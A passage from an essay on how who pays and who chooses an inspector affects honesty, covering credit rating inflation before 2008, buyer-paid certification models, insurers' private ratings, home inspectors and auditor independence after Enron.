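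The risk to a top tranche depends heavily on whether the loans default together. Take 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the tranche loses money about once in 1,200 times. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and that 46% of borrowers default in a slump and 6% default otherwise. The average default rate is still 10%, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in ten.

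An agency that had never seen a nationwide housing slump could get that probability wrong honestly, or it could pick a convenient figure to please a bank, and nobody could refute the figure until the slump came. Agencies had less room for either with corporate bonds, because they had decades of corporate defaults to learn from.

Securities with the same letter grade defaulted at very different rates. *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011), a Treasury & Risk article, reports figures from a university study of 30 years of Moody's data. Among A-rated securities, no government bonds defaulted, compared with 1.8% of corporate bonds and 27.2% of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. The default rate for the last group was about 15 times that of corporate bonds, so a buyer who assumed that an A meant the same thing for both was wrong.

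Defenders of the agencies instead test whether securities with better ratings defaulted less often. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think-tank report, looked at default rates over ten years and found that they did, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This is compatible with the figures for A ratings, because the agencies could rank the securities correctly and still rate nearly all of them much too high. Investors also needed the level of the ratings to be right, because they used the same letters to choose between a mortgage security and a corporate bond.

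In a 2012 study of how CDO ratings became inflated, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared the amount of AAA debt that a leading agency's main model allowed with the amount the agency approved. The agency frequently approved more. The likely determinants of a rating did not explain these adjustments well, and the CDOs that received larger ones later suffered worse downgrades. It is hard to blame the model for this, because the agency had departed from it.

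In 2013 Griffin and Tang, with Jordan Nickerson, tested whether issuers were shopping for the best ratings among honest agencies or the agencies were relaxing their standards to keep business. They found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If the agencies had been honest and issuers had simply hidden the bad ratings, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, since a single rating may mean that the other agency had refused to give an AAA. The three also found that an agency was more generous when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. The SEC (2025), in a staff report on rating agencies, still cites the study for the concern that agencies may relax their standards to match a more lenient competitor.

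Competition seems to have had a similar effect on ordinary corporate bonds. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied Fitch's expansion into a market that Moody's and S&P had long dominated. They report that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting default, as Bolton and colleagues' model predicts. But Fitch did not choose its markets at random, and may have grown fastest where companies were already unhappy with their ratings or where credit was becoming harder to judge.

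### Was the payment system to blame?

Some blame the failure mainly on conflict of interest, others on poor models, and others on regulation that made ratings compulsory. Payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation, because issuers also paid for corporate ratings, which held up far better. Mortgage securities were more complex, as Skreta and Veldkamp stressed, and they came from a few large banks, so an agency that refused one deal risked losing many others.

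Poor models can't explain everything either, given what Griffin and Tang found about the adjustments. Other evidence points to a conflict of interest. Moody's employees testified in congressional hearings that the company encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share after it became publicly traded. In *Rating Agency Fees*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023) obtained the fees that public bodies in Texas paid to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. After controlling for credit risk and the complexity of the bonds, they found that bodies that paid more than expected received better ratings. A bad model of the housing market can't easily explain that result, although municipal bonds are not mortgage securities, and an unusually high fee might reflect something about the borrower that the controls missed.

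S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings (*Credit Rating Inflation*, 2025), but the settlements don't establish how much of the inflation was deliberate.

Stories.Finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* examines S&P's record in the two years from July 2007, when the agency had no commercial reason to inflate its ratings of subprime mortgage securities (those made from loans to riskier borrowers). It concludes that removing the reason to inflate ratings doesn't make an agency able, or even keen, to produce accurate ones. This is a fair warning against expecting too much from proposals to have someone other than the issuer assign the agency. It is a weaker test of the conflict of interest, because S&P still had its earlier ratings to defend in 2007, and quickly admitting that they were badly wrong would have hurt its reputation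 and helped anyone thinking of suing it.

Regulation explains the buyers' behaviour better than it explains the agencies' mistakes. A bank or insurer that may hold less capital against an AAA security has a reason to buy one even if it doubts the rating, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Some evidence suggests that this mattered well before mortgage securities. Companies that received a given rating after June 1975, when the SEC gave ratings their new role, were more likely to default than companies that had received the same rating earlier. But the economy was also changing in other ways, and Bernstein and colleagues observe that researchers can't isolate the value of the information in modern ratings while so many rules and contracts depend on them.

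The most convincing account combines the three. The agencies had a reason to err in the issuers' favour, the new securities let them make large errors before anyone could prove it, and many buyers had little reason to object. There is good evidence that payment by issuers raises ratings, but not that this effect, which was a fifth of a rating category in the 1970s, could alone have caused the losses of 2008.

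### How the agencies earn their money now

Issuers still pay for most ratings. The SEC staff report of January 2025 calls this the "primary business model", though it breaks down revenue by agency size, not by who paid. In 2023 S&P, Moody's and Fitch took 91.9% of the recognised agencies' revenue, with S&P earning $3.3 billion and Moody's $2.9 billion. The three accounted for about 94% of the 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of that year, down from 98.8% in 2007.

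The large agencies are less secure in asset-backed securities, a category that includes the mortgage securities that caused the trouble. They had only 67% of the ratings there, because two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, have become serious competitors. Elsewhere, habit and contracts protect the large agencies. Many investment funds have guidelines that list the agencies whose ratings they will accept, and some bond indices include only bonds rated by particular agencies. An issuer that wants those buyers has to use those agencies, even if a smaller one is just as good.

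American law still lets issuers pay for ratings but tries to limit the damage. An agency may not let its sales staff take part in setting a rating, and when an analyst leaves, it must have a procedure for checking whether a conflict of interest influenced the analyst's ratings. The SEC examines every recognised agency each year. In 2023 its staff found that one small agency's performance measure rewarded analysts for producing ratings quickly, regardless of quality. The agency dropped the measure. But the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The examinations can catch bad procedures, but they can't replace a back-check of the ratings because SEC staff don't assess the ratings' quality.

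Another rule bars an agency from issuing a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. In the kettle example, this would cap V. The rule can restrain a small agency but hardly restrains the largest ones, since a client would have to pay S&P about $330 million a year to reach the limit. In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from the rule after a client asked it for an unexpectedly large number of ratings. Egan-Jones (2026) complained that the SEC had ignored that most of the agency's business comes from investors, which in the agency's view creates fewer conflicts. But the rule also makes sense when the clients are investors, because an agency can become dependent on any client that is large enough.

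After several companies with top ratings defaulted, some Chinese agencies began piloting a system in which investors pay, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025). This is the opposite of the change Moody's made in 1970. Simplified summaries will stay free, and the agencies are likely to charge for the full analysis. Charging this way might reduce the problem of copying, if investors who already know the grade will still pay for the analysis.

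In the United States, investors increasingly commission ratings themselves, often private ones that the agency does not publish. SEC staff think the pressure to shop for a high rating is stronger with private ratings, because outsiders can't scrutinise them. An insurer that can hold less capital against a better-rated bond may want a generous rating as much as any issuer does.

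## When buyers pay: free riding, hidden results and buyers who want a pass

Making buyers pay for inspections does not by itself prevent capture. It removes the inspector's financial reason to please the seller but creates one to please the buyers, who don't always want the truth. Some insurers, for example, gain from generous ratings. Buyer payment is most useful when a wrong pass would hurt the buyers, and even then the inspector may struggle to collect enough money from them.

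### A thousand buyers and one inspection

Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of buying the same model of kettle, and each would gain $50 from knowing whether it is safe. An inspection costs $20,000. Together the buyers would gain $50,000, but no single buyer will spend $20,000 to gain $50. If they split the cost, each would pay $20 and be $30 better off. But each would do better still by letting the other 999 pay and then asking a neighbour for the result. Economists call this free riding, and if enough people do it, the buyers can't raise the $20,000 and nobody inspects the kettle.

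An inspector can get round the problem by doing the work at its own expense and selling the result only to subscribers. With 1,000 subscribers, it breaks even at $20 each. If half of them copy the result from friends instead, it has to charge the other half $40. With fewer than 400 subscribers, it would have to charge more than $50, which is more than the result is worth to anyone. The inspector therefore has to keep its results from people who haven't paid. Rating agencies found this harder once offices had photocopiers.

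This secrecy is wasteful, because once the inspector has tested the kettle, telling one more person costs almost nothing. Suppose that 600 of the buyers would gain $60 each from the result and the other 400 only $35, so that the total is still $50,000. If the inspector charges $35, everyone subscribes and it takes in $35,000. If it charges $60, only the first 600 subscribe, but it takes in $36,000. An inspector that wants to maximize revenue will charge $60, and 400 people will go without information worth $14,000 to them. The neighbours whose house might catch fire get no warning either. The same problem arises with AI systems, which can harm people who never bought them.

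Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests household products, accepts this compromise. According to Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, it sells its results only to consumers and carries no advertisements from manufacturers. Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany do much the same. All three are non-profit and get some of their money from sources other than consumers. Consumer Reports receives grants from foundations and government, and Stiftung Warentest received €3.5 million in government subsidies, compared with sales of €39.5 million in 2012.

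In the kettle example, a false pass paid off when q × V was greater than p × L. Consumer Reports has little to gain from flattering a manufacturer, because the manufacturer pays it no fees that it could withdraw. That puts q × V close to zero, unless the manufacturer can threaten something else, such as a lawsuit. Consumer Reports also has something to lose from a false pass, because subscribers who buy a bad kettle on its advice may cancel.

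Manufacturers can still interfere with a test they don't pay for. Stiftung Warentest used to order its test products directly from producers, until it found that they were manipulating the samples. It now buys the products off the shelf. A rating agency can't do the same with a complicated mortgage security, because it needs information from the issuer no matter who pays for the rating.

### What buyers can learn from a missing certificate

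Stahl and Strausz argue that buyers usually learn more when sellers pay. Their model has one seller, one buyer and one certifier. The product is either good or bad, and only the seller knows which. The certifier sets its fee, and then the seller sets a price. In one version, the seller decides whether to order a certificate, and in the other, the buyer decides. If hired, the certifier announces whether the product is good or bad. The buyer then chooses whether to buy.

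The following numbers fit the model but don't come from the paper. A good product is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $50 to make. A bad one is worth $20 and costs nothing to make. One seller in four can make the good product. Without a certifier, buyers can't tell the products apart and will pay at most the average value, $40. That is less than the $50 it costs to make a good product, so only bad ones reach the market. This is the "lemons" problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970.

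If sellers can order certificates, a good seller will pay up to $50 for one, because it lets him sell his product, which cost him $50, for $100. A bad seller won't pay anything, since a certificate would only confirm that his product is bad. A buyer who sees no certificate can therefore infer that the product is bad and offer $20 for it. Only good sellers hire the certifier, using the certificate as a signal, but buyers learn the quality of every product.

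If buyers order the certificates instead, a missing certificate reveals nothing about the product, because the buyer chose not to order it. Buyers use certification to check sellers they have doubts about. Good sellers ask a high price, and some bad sellers ask the same price in the hope that the buyer won't check. Every bad seller would do this if buyers never checked, but none would if buyers always did, and checking would then be a waste of money. The market therefore settles where some bad sellers ask the high price and buyers check some of the time.

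The certifier's fee affects how many sellers bluff. The table gives the results for 100 sellers, assuming inspections cost the certifier nothing.

| | Sellers order, $50 fee | Buyers order, $15 fee | Buyers order, $20 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a supposedly good product | $100 | $80 | $60 |
| Good products at that price | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Bad products at that price | 0 | 8 | 25 |
| Inspections | 25 | 25 | 33 |
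| Bad products that buyers purchase at that price | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Certifier's income | $1,250 | $375 | $667 |

When buyers order the inspections, the certifier earns more by charging $20 than $15, although three times as many bad sellers bluff. At $20, half of the expensive products are bad, so buyers are as uncertain as possible about whether an expensive product is good. Buyers will pay most for an inspection when they know least, so a profit-seeking certifier paid by buyers gains from keeping quality hard to judge.

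Stahl and Strausz conclude that seller payment is better for society and more profitable for certifiers, so commercial certifiers will choose it without a regulator's help. They point to the German car industry, where the supplier rather than the buyer asks for the test of a car module in about 80% of cases.

They make an exception for certifiers that can charge less than an inspection costs, as Consumer Reports may be able to do with its grants. If a subsidy made inspections free in the example, buyers could check four in five products at the high price, and no bad seller would gain by bluffing. This would take 20 inspections per 100 sellers, five fewer than when sellers pay. So even a model that otherwise favours having sellers pay supports a case for publicly funding an inspector that works for buyers.

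### When the certifier can lie or cut corners

Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier always reports the truth. They regard capture as a serious problem but leave it out, partly because a bad seller would like to bribe the certifier no matter who ordered the inspection. The assumption is reasonable for car parts, because faults show up in use and a certifier that cheats will probably get caught. It is much less reasonable for mortgage securities, and Stahl and Strausz accept that investors should pay for ratings if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay.

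Without honest certificates, the advantage of seller payment can disappear. A bad seller in the example would gain $80 from a false certificate, while a good seller will pay only $50 for a true one. If the certifier passed a third of the bad products, half of the certified products would be bad, which is the same proportion as among the expensive products when buyers pay $20 for inspections. If it passed all of them, a certified product would be worth only $40 on average. Good sellers would leave the market, just as they would if there were no certifier. A missing certificate would also reveal little, since it might mean only that the seller had refused to pay. (Even with an honest certifier, a small firm may lack a certificate because it can't afford one.)

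*On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that honest certifiers can also hide information if they have to charge every client the same fee. Suppose three products are worth $20, $60 and $100, and any of them would sell for $20 without a certificate. A certifier that can vary its fees by grade will charge the three sellers nothing, $40 and $80, for a total of $120, and tell buyers exactly what each product is worth. If it must charge a flat fee, it can make the same $120 by charging each seller $40 and giving all three products the same certificate, because buyers will then pay the average value, $60, for any of them.

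Flat fees make the market in this model less transparent but no less efficient, because all three products still sell and buyers pay a fair price on average. However, the buyer who gets the $20 product overpays, and is also in danger if the product is worth so little because it can catch fire. A regulator that imposes a flat fee to remove the reward for a good grade should therefore also specify what the certificate must reveal.

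*Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2016) models a rating agency whose ratings investors use to decide whether to finance a firm. The quality of a rating depends on the agency's effort, which nobody else can observe. The paper compares the results when the rating is ordered by the firm, by investors, or by a planner acting for society as a whole.

Rating errors are largest when the firm orders the rating. They are smaller when investors order it, but still larger than would be best for society. This is plausibly because investors lose their money when a bad project gets a good rating, so they have more reason than the firm to pay for careful work. Investors also use ratings more than the firm or a social planner would, because an investor can gain from a rating that produces nothing for the economy. For example, an investor who spends $2 on a rating and so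 avoids overpaying for a bond by $3 is $1 better off. But the seller receives $3 less, so the $2 was spent on a rating that only moved money between them.

The two models lead to different advice because different things can go wrong in them. Stahl and Strausz's certifier never makes a mistake, so a more demanding customer can't improve its work, and the choice of who should pay depends on what buyers can infer from who gets certified. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's agency may do careless work, so it matters who has a reason to pay for more careful work. Their conclusions about the number of inspections are more similar than they first appear. In the example, buyers facing the $20 fee ordered 33 inspections, while sellers ordered 25.

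Stahl and Strausz's argument for seller payment seems more relevant to simple tests that anyone can repeat, such as whether a kettle's casing gets too hot. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model is a better guide to complicated judgements, where outsiders can't easily tell whether the inspector did the work. In that model, investor payment does better than firm payment on accuracy, but not on the number of ratings ordered. Both models assume that the buyer wants an accurate verdict, but some buyers would prefer a favourable one.

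### Insurers that gain from a generous rating

American life insurers own about 30% of the country's corporate bonds. Their regulators require them to hold capital, their own money that can absorb losses before policyholders suffer, in amounts that depend on the bonds' ratings. Until 2021, the basic requirement for $100 million of bonds was $390,000, whether they were rated AAA or A−. A reform that year replaced six broad rating categories with twenty narrower ones. The basic requirement is now $160,000 for AAA bonds and $1.02 million for A− bonds, so an insurer gains more from a slightly better rating than it used to.

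Insurers have bought many more bonds with private ratings, which only the issuer and certain investors see. The share of life insurers' bonds with such ratings rose from roughly 5% at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024, according to *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026). S&P Global (2026) found that life insurers bought nearly $30 billion of these bonds in a single quarter. About 95% of those were rated investment grade (BBB− or higher).

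Gschossmann and colleagues compared publicly and privately rated bonds from the same company in the same quarter, allowing for differences in the bonds' terms. The privately rated bonds had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower, so an insurer could hold about $1.9 million less capital against a $100 million bond. A bond's charge also fell when it moved from a public rating to a private one. Yet privately rated bonds paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same rating, which suggests that investors considered them riskier. Some of the extra interest could instead compensate investors for holding bonds that are harder to sell, although the researchers allowed for whether a bond was privately placed.

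The insurers that stood to lose most from the 2021 reform moved furthest into privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. They didn't make a similar move into privately placed bonds with public ratings, so they seem to have been attracted by the private ratings and not by the private market in general. The reform appeared to make the affected insurers' bonds safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared when Gschossmann and colleagues corrected for the generosity of private ratings.

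An insurer may knowingly buy a privately rated bond that is riskier than its rating implies. If the bond defaults, the insurer loses money, but if enough such bonds default to ruin the insurer, policyholders and whoever protects them will bear part of the loss. They and the regulator need an accurate rating more than the insurer does.

### The regulators' figures and the dispute over them

The Securities Valuation Office of the NAIC, the insurance commissioners' association, grades bonds that lack a usable rating from an agency. In 2023, 109 securities moved from one of the office's grades to a private rating. About 97% received a better grade, and the average improvement was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). (A notch is the smallest step on the scale, such as from A to A−.) The average was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9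 at large ones, and 17 securities moved up into investment grade, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*.

These figures probably overstate how generous private ratings are on average, because the 109 securities weren't a random sample and an insurer had little reason to replace the office's grade with a worse one. The comparison therefore looks like evidence that insurers shopped for ratings, but it doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate, since the office may have been too strict.

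The NAIC later withdrew the report, in August 2024 according to The DESK and in May 2025 according to Gschossmann and colleagues. The NAIC said it was considering how the public might misconstrue or misuse its information. When the rating agency Fitch nevertheless relied on the figures, its competitor KBRA accused Fitch of sacrificing its integrity for market share. Fitch replied that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached similar conclusions.

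Both agencies had a commercial interest in the argument. More than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use come from small and medium-sized agencies, including KBRA, Egan-Jones and DBRS, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). Fitch and the other large agencies presumably want a bigger share of this business.

Better evidence would come from what happened to the bonds afterwards, which Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi studied in work summarised by Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). They found that privately rated bonds were twice as likely to become impaired as publicly rated bonds with the same rating, yet agencies downgraded them less often, as Institutional Investor reports. A bond is impaired when its holder has to write down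 its value because of expected losses. An overly strict valuation office can't explain this result as easily, because the result doesn't depend on the office's opinion. But the paper had not been peer reviewed when Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) appeared in June. KBRA's *Private Credit*, a reply to the study, questions its methods and interpretation but accepts that private ratings deserve scrutiny.

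It is not clear who paid for most of these ratings. SEC staff describe investors commissioning private ratings, but the law firm Mayer Brown, in an account of talks over the NAIC's rules, refers to the issuer's contract with the rating agency. Both arrangements seem to exist, and the figures above don't separate them. The figures are good evidence that a buyer can benefit from an inflated rating, but they don't measure the effect of having the buyer pay for it. Even when the issuer pays, it may be acting on the insurer's preferences, because it wants a rating that will make insurers buy the bond.

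In either case, the agency has a reason to be generous. A strict rating may send the client to a competitor, so q is substantial. V can be large because the same clients return with more bonds. The chance of discovery is low while outsiders can't see the ratings and the bonds haven't defaulted. L is small if the agency's main users benefit from its leniency, unless the regulator stops accepting its ratings.

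An episode in 2023 suggests how much the regulator's acceptance of a rating matters to insurers. The NAIC was considering a plan to let its valuation office override a rating that differed from its own by three or more notches. Carrier Management (2023) reported the investment bank Piper Sandler's claim that a growing number of insurers had stopped buying certain deals rated by KBRA and Egan-Jones. Piper Sandler was complaining about disruption to the market, so it had reason to emphasise the damage. If the claim is right, though, these insurers stopped buying because the ratings might no longer reduce their capital charges, not because they had learned anything new about the bonds.

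The NAIC adopted a version of the plan in August 2024 and then delayed its start beyond January 2026, according to KBRA. Minutes of a summer 2026 meeting record a report to the NAIC that the new power was operational. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes how the power works. If the valuation office finds a rating unreasonable, it asks the insurers that hold the bond for information. They have 45 to 90 days to supply it, and the office then does its own analysis. If its grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches, it can ask a group of state regulators to set the rating aside. The insurer and the agency can argue their case before the group votes.

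This back-check is limited, because the NAIC expects to use it only in the most egregious cases. The average gap in its withdrawn report, 2.74 notches, would not have met the threshold, so the check is unlikely to catch an agency that is routinely two notches too generous. Sonnichsen and colleagues also acknowledge that the NAIC accepts any SEC-recognised agency that applies. The NAIC is now developing a way to assess the agencies themselves, which could catch steady leniency that a review of individual bonds would miss.

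Egan-Jones has worked for buyers with different interests. When investors were paying it for warnings, its coverage seems to have made S&P's ratings more responsive. But Gschossmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bonsall and others which found that Egan-Jones, by then heavily involved in private ratings, issued more optimistically biased ratings. The agency attributes its strong position in private debt partly to its "excellent performance". Its methods may have changed over time, but a simpler possibility is that strictness appeals to investors who want early warnings but not to insurers who want low capital charges.

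### House buyers who borrow an agent's inspector

House buyers have good reason to want an accurate inspection, since they will live in the house. But first-time buyers rarely know any inspectors, and may hire one recommended by the estate agent, who usually earns a commission only if the sale goes through. The buyer pays the inspector, but the agent can keep sending the inspector new customers.

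Suppose an inspection costs $400 and an agent sends an inspector 20 clients a year. Over five years these referrals are worth $40,000. If a blunt report about the roof would ruin a sale and raise the chance that the agent stops recommending the inspector by 10 percentage points, it would cost the inspector $4,000 on average. Playing down the fault might carry a 10% chance of losing $20,000 through a claim or damage to the inspector's reputation, an average of $2,000. The inspector therefore does better by playing down the fault, even though the buyer, who is paying for the inspection, wants the truth.

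If the buyer had found the inspector independently, V would be perhaps $1,000, from the buyer's next house and a few recommendations to friends. An honest report would then put only about $100 at risk, less than the expected loss from even a small chance of a claim. A contract that limited the inspector's liability to the $400 fee would reduce L and so weaken the incentive to report honestly.

These numbers are only illustrative, and agents also have reasons to recommend good inspectors. A buyer who finds a rotten roof a month after moving in may blame the agent, and agents depend on recommendations themselves. Still, as with the kettle laboratory, assigning inspectors at random from a list of licensed ones would remove most of the pressure, even if buyers kept paying the same $400.

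## Company auditors: paid by owners, chosen by managers

Shareholders pay for the audit of their company's accounts, because the fee comes out of its profits, but for a long time managers usually chose the auditor in practice. Auditors were therefore checking the work of people who could replace them. Reformers have since tried to change who hires the auditor while shareholders still pay, so company audits are a useful test of whether it matters who chooses the auditor, apart from who pays.

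An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements present its finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. An error is material if it could affect a reasonable investor's decision. The auditor tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with outsiders such as banks, and questions the managers' estimates. A clean opinion offers reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and it doesn't mean the company is well run or its shares are worth buying.

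Much of this work involves judgement. Suppose customers owe a company $200 million, and a reasonable person could expect between 2% and 4% of it to go unpaid. Assuming 2% rather than 4% adds $4 million to profit. If the chief executive gets a $500,000 bonus only if profit includes that $4 million, an auditor who accepts the 2% figure is worth a lot to them. If the audit costs $5 million and the chief executive owns 0.1% of the shares, they bear only $5,000 of the fee.

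### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting it had overstated several years of profits. It had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had given those accounts clean opinions. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting.

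The $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without Enron. The Houston office and the partner in charge of the audit had much more to lose. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and decided to keep it. An internal email about the meeting suggested that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Enron could also influence who reviewed its accounting without changing auditors. The next month, Enron complained about Carl Bass, a partner on Andersen's technical standards team who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen stopped him from working on Enron matters.

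The consulting fees, which people often blame for Andersen's failure, were only part of what Andersen stood to lose. Enron's managers could also have taken the $25 million audit elsewhere. In the terms of the kettle example, a ban on consulting would have roughly halved V, the value of the client, without changing q, the added chance of losing that client after an honest verdict.

Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents in the autumn of 2001. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The risk of such a collapse had not been enough to make its Houston office audit Enron strictly. One likely reason is that the people closest to Enron received much of the benefit of keeping it as a client, while partners all over the world shared the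 loss. The collapse also left four very large audit firms instead of five, which makes it harder for a government to threaten any of them with the same fate.

### What Congress changed in 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen also audited, admitted to an even larger fraud. The act gave the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor to an audit committee of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company. It barred auditors from selling their clients many other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems and internal auditing. Auditors can still give tax advice if the committee approves it in advance. The partner who leads an audit and the one who reviews it must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely.

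The act also created a public inspector of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a nonprofit corporation, and the SEC appoints its board members. Its money comes mainly from a levy that section 109 of the act lets it collect from public companies and broker-dealers, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. The levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million. Companies must pay the levy and can't choose the inspectors, so the PCAOB uses pooled funding to check auditors whom companies still hire individually.

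Some evidence suggests that a strong audit committee protects an auditor who delivers bad news. In 2003 Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal studied companies whose auditors had just warned that the business might not survive. Those with more independent committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards, which means a lower q. But companies that set up independent committees may also have had more scrupulous managers. The act is hard to evaluate because it applied to nearly all American public companies at about the same time, leaving few similar companies for comparison.

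Audit committees still depend on managers for much of what they know about the auditor. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, informal discussions with management still play a meaningful role in how they judge an auditor's quality and independence. This reliance is understandable because finance staff work with the auditor every day and directors don't, but an auditor who has annoyed the finance chief may get a poor reference.

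The same difficulty affects proposals to make companies change audit firms regularly or put the work out to tender. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) notes that such rules may not work if managers have substantial influence over the appointment. A company that must change its auditor every ten years can still choose a lenient one each time. The experiments in *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence* compared changing the firm with changing only the partner, each after five years. Non-professional investors saw no significant difference in auditor independence between the two, but thought auditors more independent when the audit committee was strong. The experiments measured beliefs about hypothetical audits, so they show what reassures investors but not what makes auditors stricter.

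### Letting investors choose, in a laboratory

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested a more direct reform. They ran experimental markets, some where managers could hire and fire the auditor and others where investors could.

Outside a laboratory, researchers can't be sure whether an auditor missed a problem or chose to ignore it. They usually have to infer an auditor's independence from the accounts, which also depend on the economy, the industry and the managers. In a laboratory experiment, Mayhew and Pike measured violations of independence directly and found that the proportion of violations fell significantly when investors took over the power to hire and fire auditors. Because the experimenters set the rules, this is stronger evidence that who chooses an auditor affects the auditor's honesty than a comparison between companies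 that chose their own arrangements.

The size of the effect in a real company is less clear. Students playing for modest sums don't risk losing a professional licence or being sued. Those risks might make real auditors more honest under either rule, so changing the rule would make less difference. But a real auditor may spend years working beside the client's staff and have a career that depends on one account, so the pressure from managers could be stronger than in the experiment.

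The number of investors is a bigger problem. A laboratory market has a few, who can quickly learn how an auditor behaves. A listed company may have hundreds of thousands, and most of them would be tempted to leave the work of studying audit firms to others. Many would probably vote as the board recommended. A pension fund with a $500 million stake would have more reason to choose carefully, as would an insurer that covered investors' losses from false accounts.

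Shareholders don't all want strict accounts either. Someone planning to sell next month gains if the company overstates its profit, and whoever buys the shares loses. Long-term owners and future buyers have more need of the truth, but future buyers can't vote. The experiment therefore supports taking the choice of auditor away from managers, but gives only limited support for letting all shareholders vote on it. It didn't test American audit committees, whose members are directors rather than the investors themselves.

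### Did consulting fees make auditors lenient?

In early 2001 the SEC began requiring companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. Two teams used the new figures and reached conflicting conclusions about whether consulting fees made auditors lenient.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson looked in 2002 for signs that managers were manipulating profits. One sign was that a company had met or only slightly beaten analysts' forecasts. Another was its accruals, the adjustments that separate reported profit from cash, such as income from sales that customers haven't yet paid for. A statistical model predicts how large a company's accruals should be. If the model predicts $4 million and the company reports $7 million, the $3 million difference counts as discretionary, meaning it may reflect the managers' choices.

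They found that companies that paid their auditors more for services other than auditing had larger discretionary accruals and more often beat forecasts by suspiciously small margins. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs. The result for audit fees counts against the simplest theory, that any dollar from a client makes an auditor more reluctant to offend it. One explanation is that a higher audit fee also pays for more auditing.

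Also in 2002, Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam looked instead at companies in financial distress. An auditor must warn investors if there is substantial doubt that a company can keep going for another year. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, those earning more from consulting should have given fewer of these going-concern warnings. The researchers found no significant connection between consulting fees and warnings.

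Both results could be correct, because they concern different decisions. A going-concern warning is the auditor's own choice, so it measures the auditor's behaviour more directly than accruals do. But the pressure to be lenient may be unusually weak in this decision. A client about to go bankrupt has few future fees to offer, so V is small. If it collapses within the year, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, so p, the chance of discovery, is high. An auditor might be honest in these cases and still let a healthy client use a convenient estimate of its bad debts.

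Accruals can reveal this smaller kind of leniency, but they are a noisy measure. A fast-growing company may buy a lot of consulting and also have unusual accruals because it is growing. In 2003 Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew found that the link between consulting fees and accruals depended on how researchers measured accruals, and they found no systematic evidence that the fees had compromised auditors.

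In 2004, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz reported on restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. They found no significant association between restatements and auditors' fees for two of the services Congress had restricted, internal auditing and the design of financial systems. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer restatements, perhaps because the auditors learned things that helped with the audit. Fees for other services, which companies had not specified, had some association with more restatements.

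Brown, Falaschetti and Orlando (2008) observed that scholarly research didn't support the popular view that auditors' lack of independence led to the bad accounts in the scandals. They also criticised earlier studies for ignoring the possibility that consulting fees could improve a company's accounts. The evidence doesn't justify much confidence that consulting fees were a major cause of bad audits. But it is also little help in judging the effect of letting managers choose the auditor, because managers generally had great influence over that choice whether or not their company bought consulting. If an auditor already fears losing a large audit fee, adding consulting fees may not change its behaviour very much.

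### The inspectors' latest results

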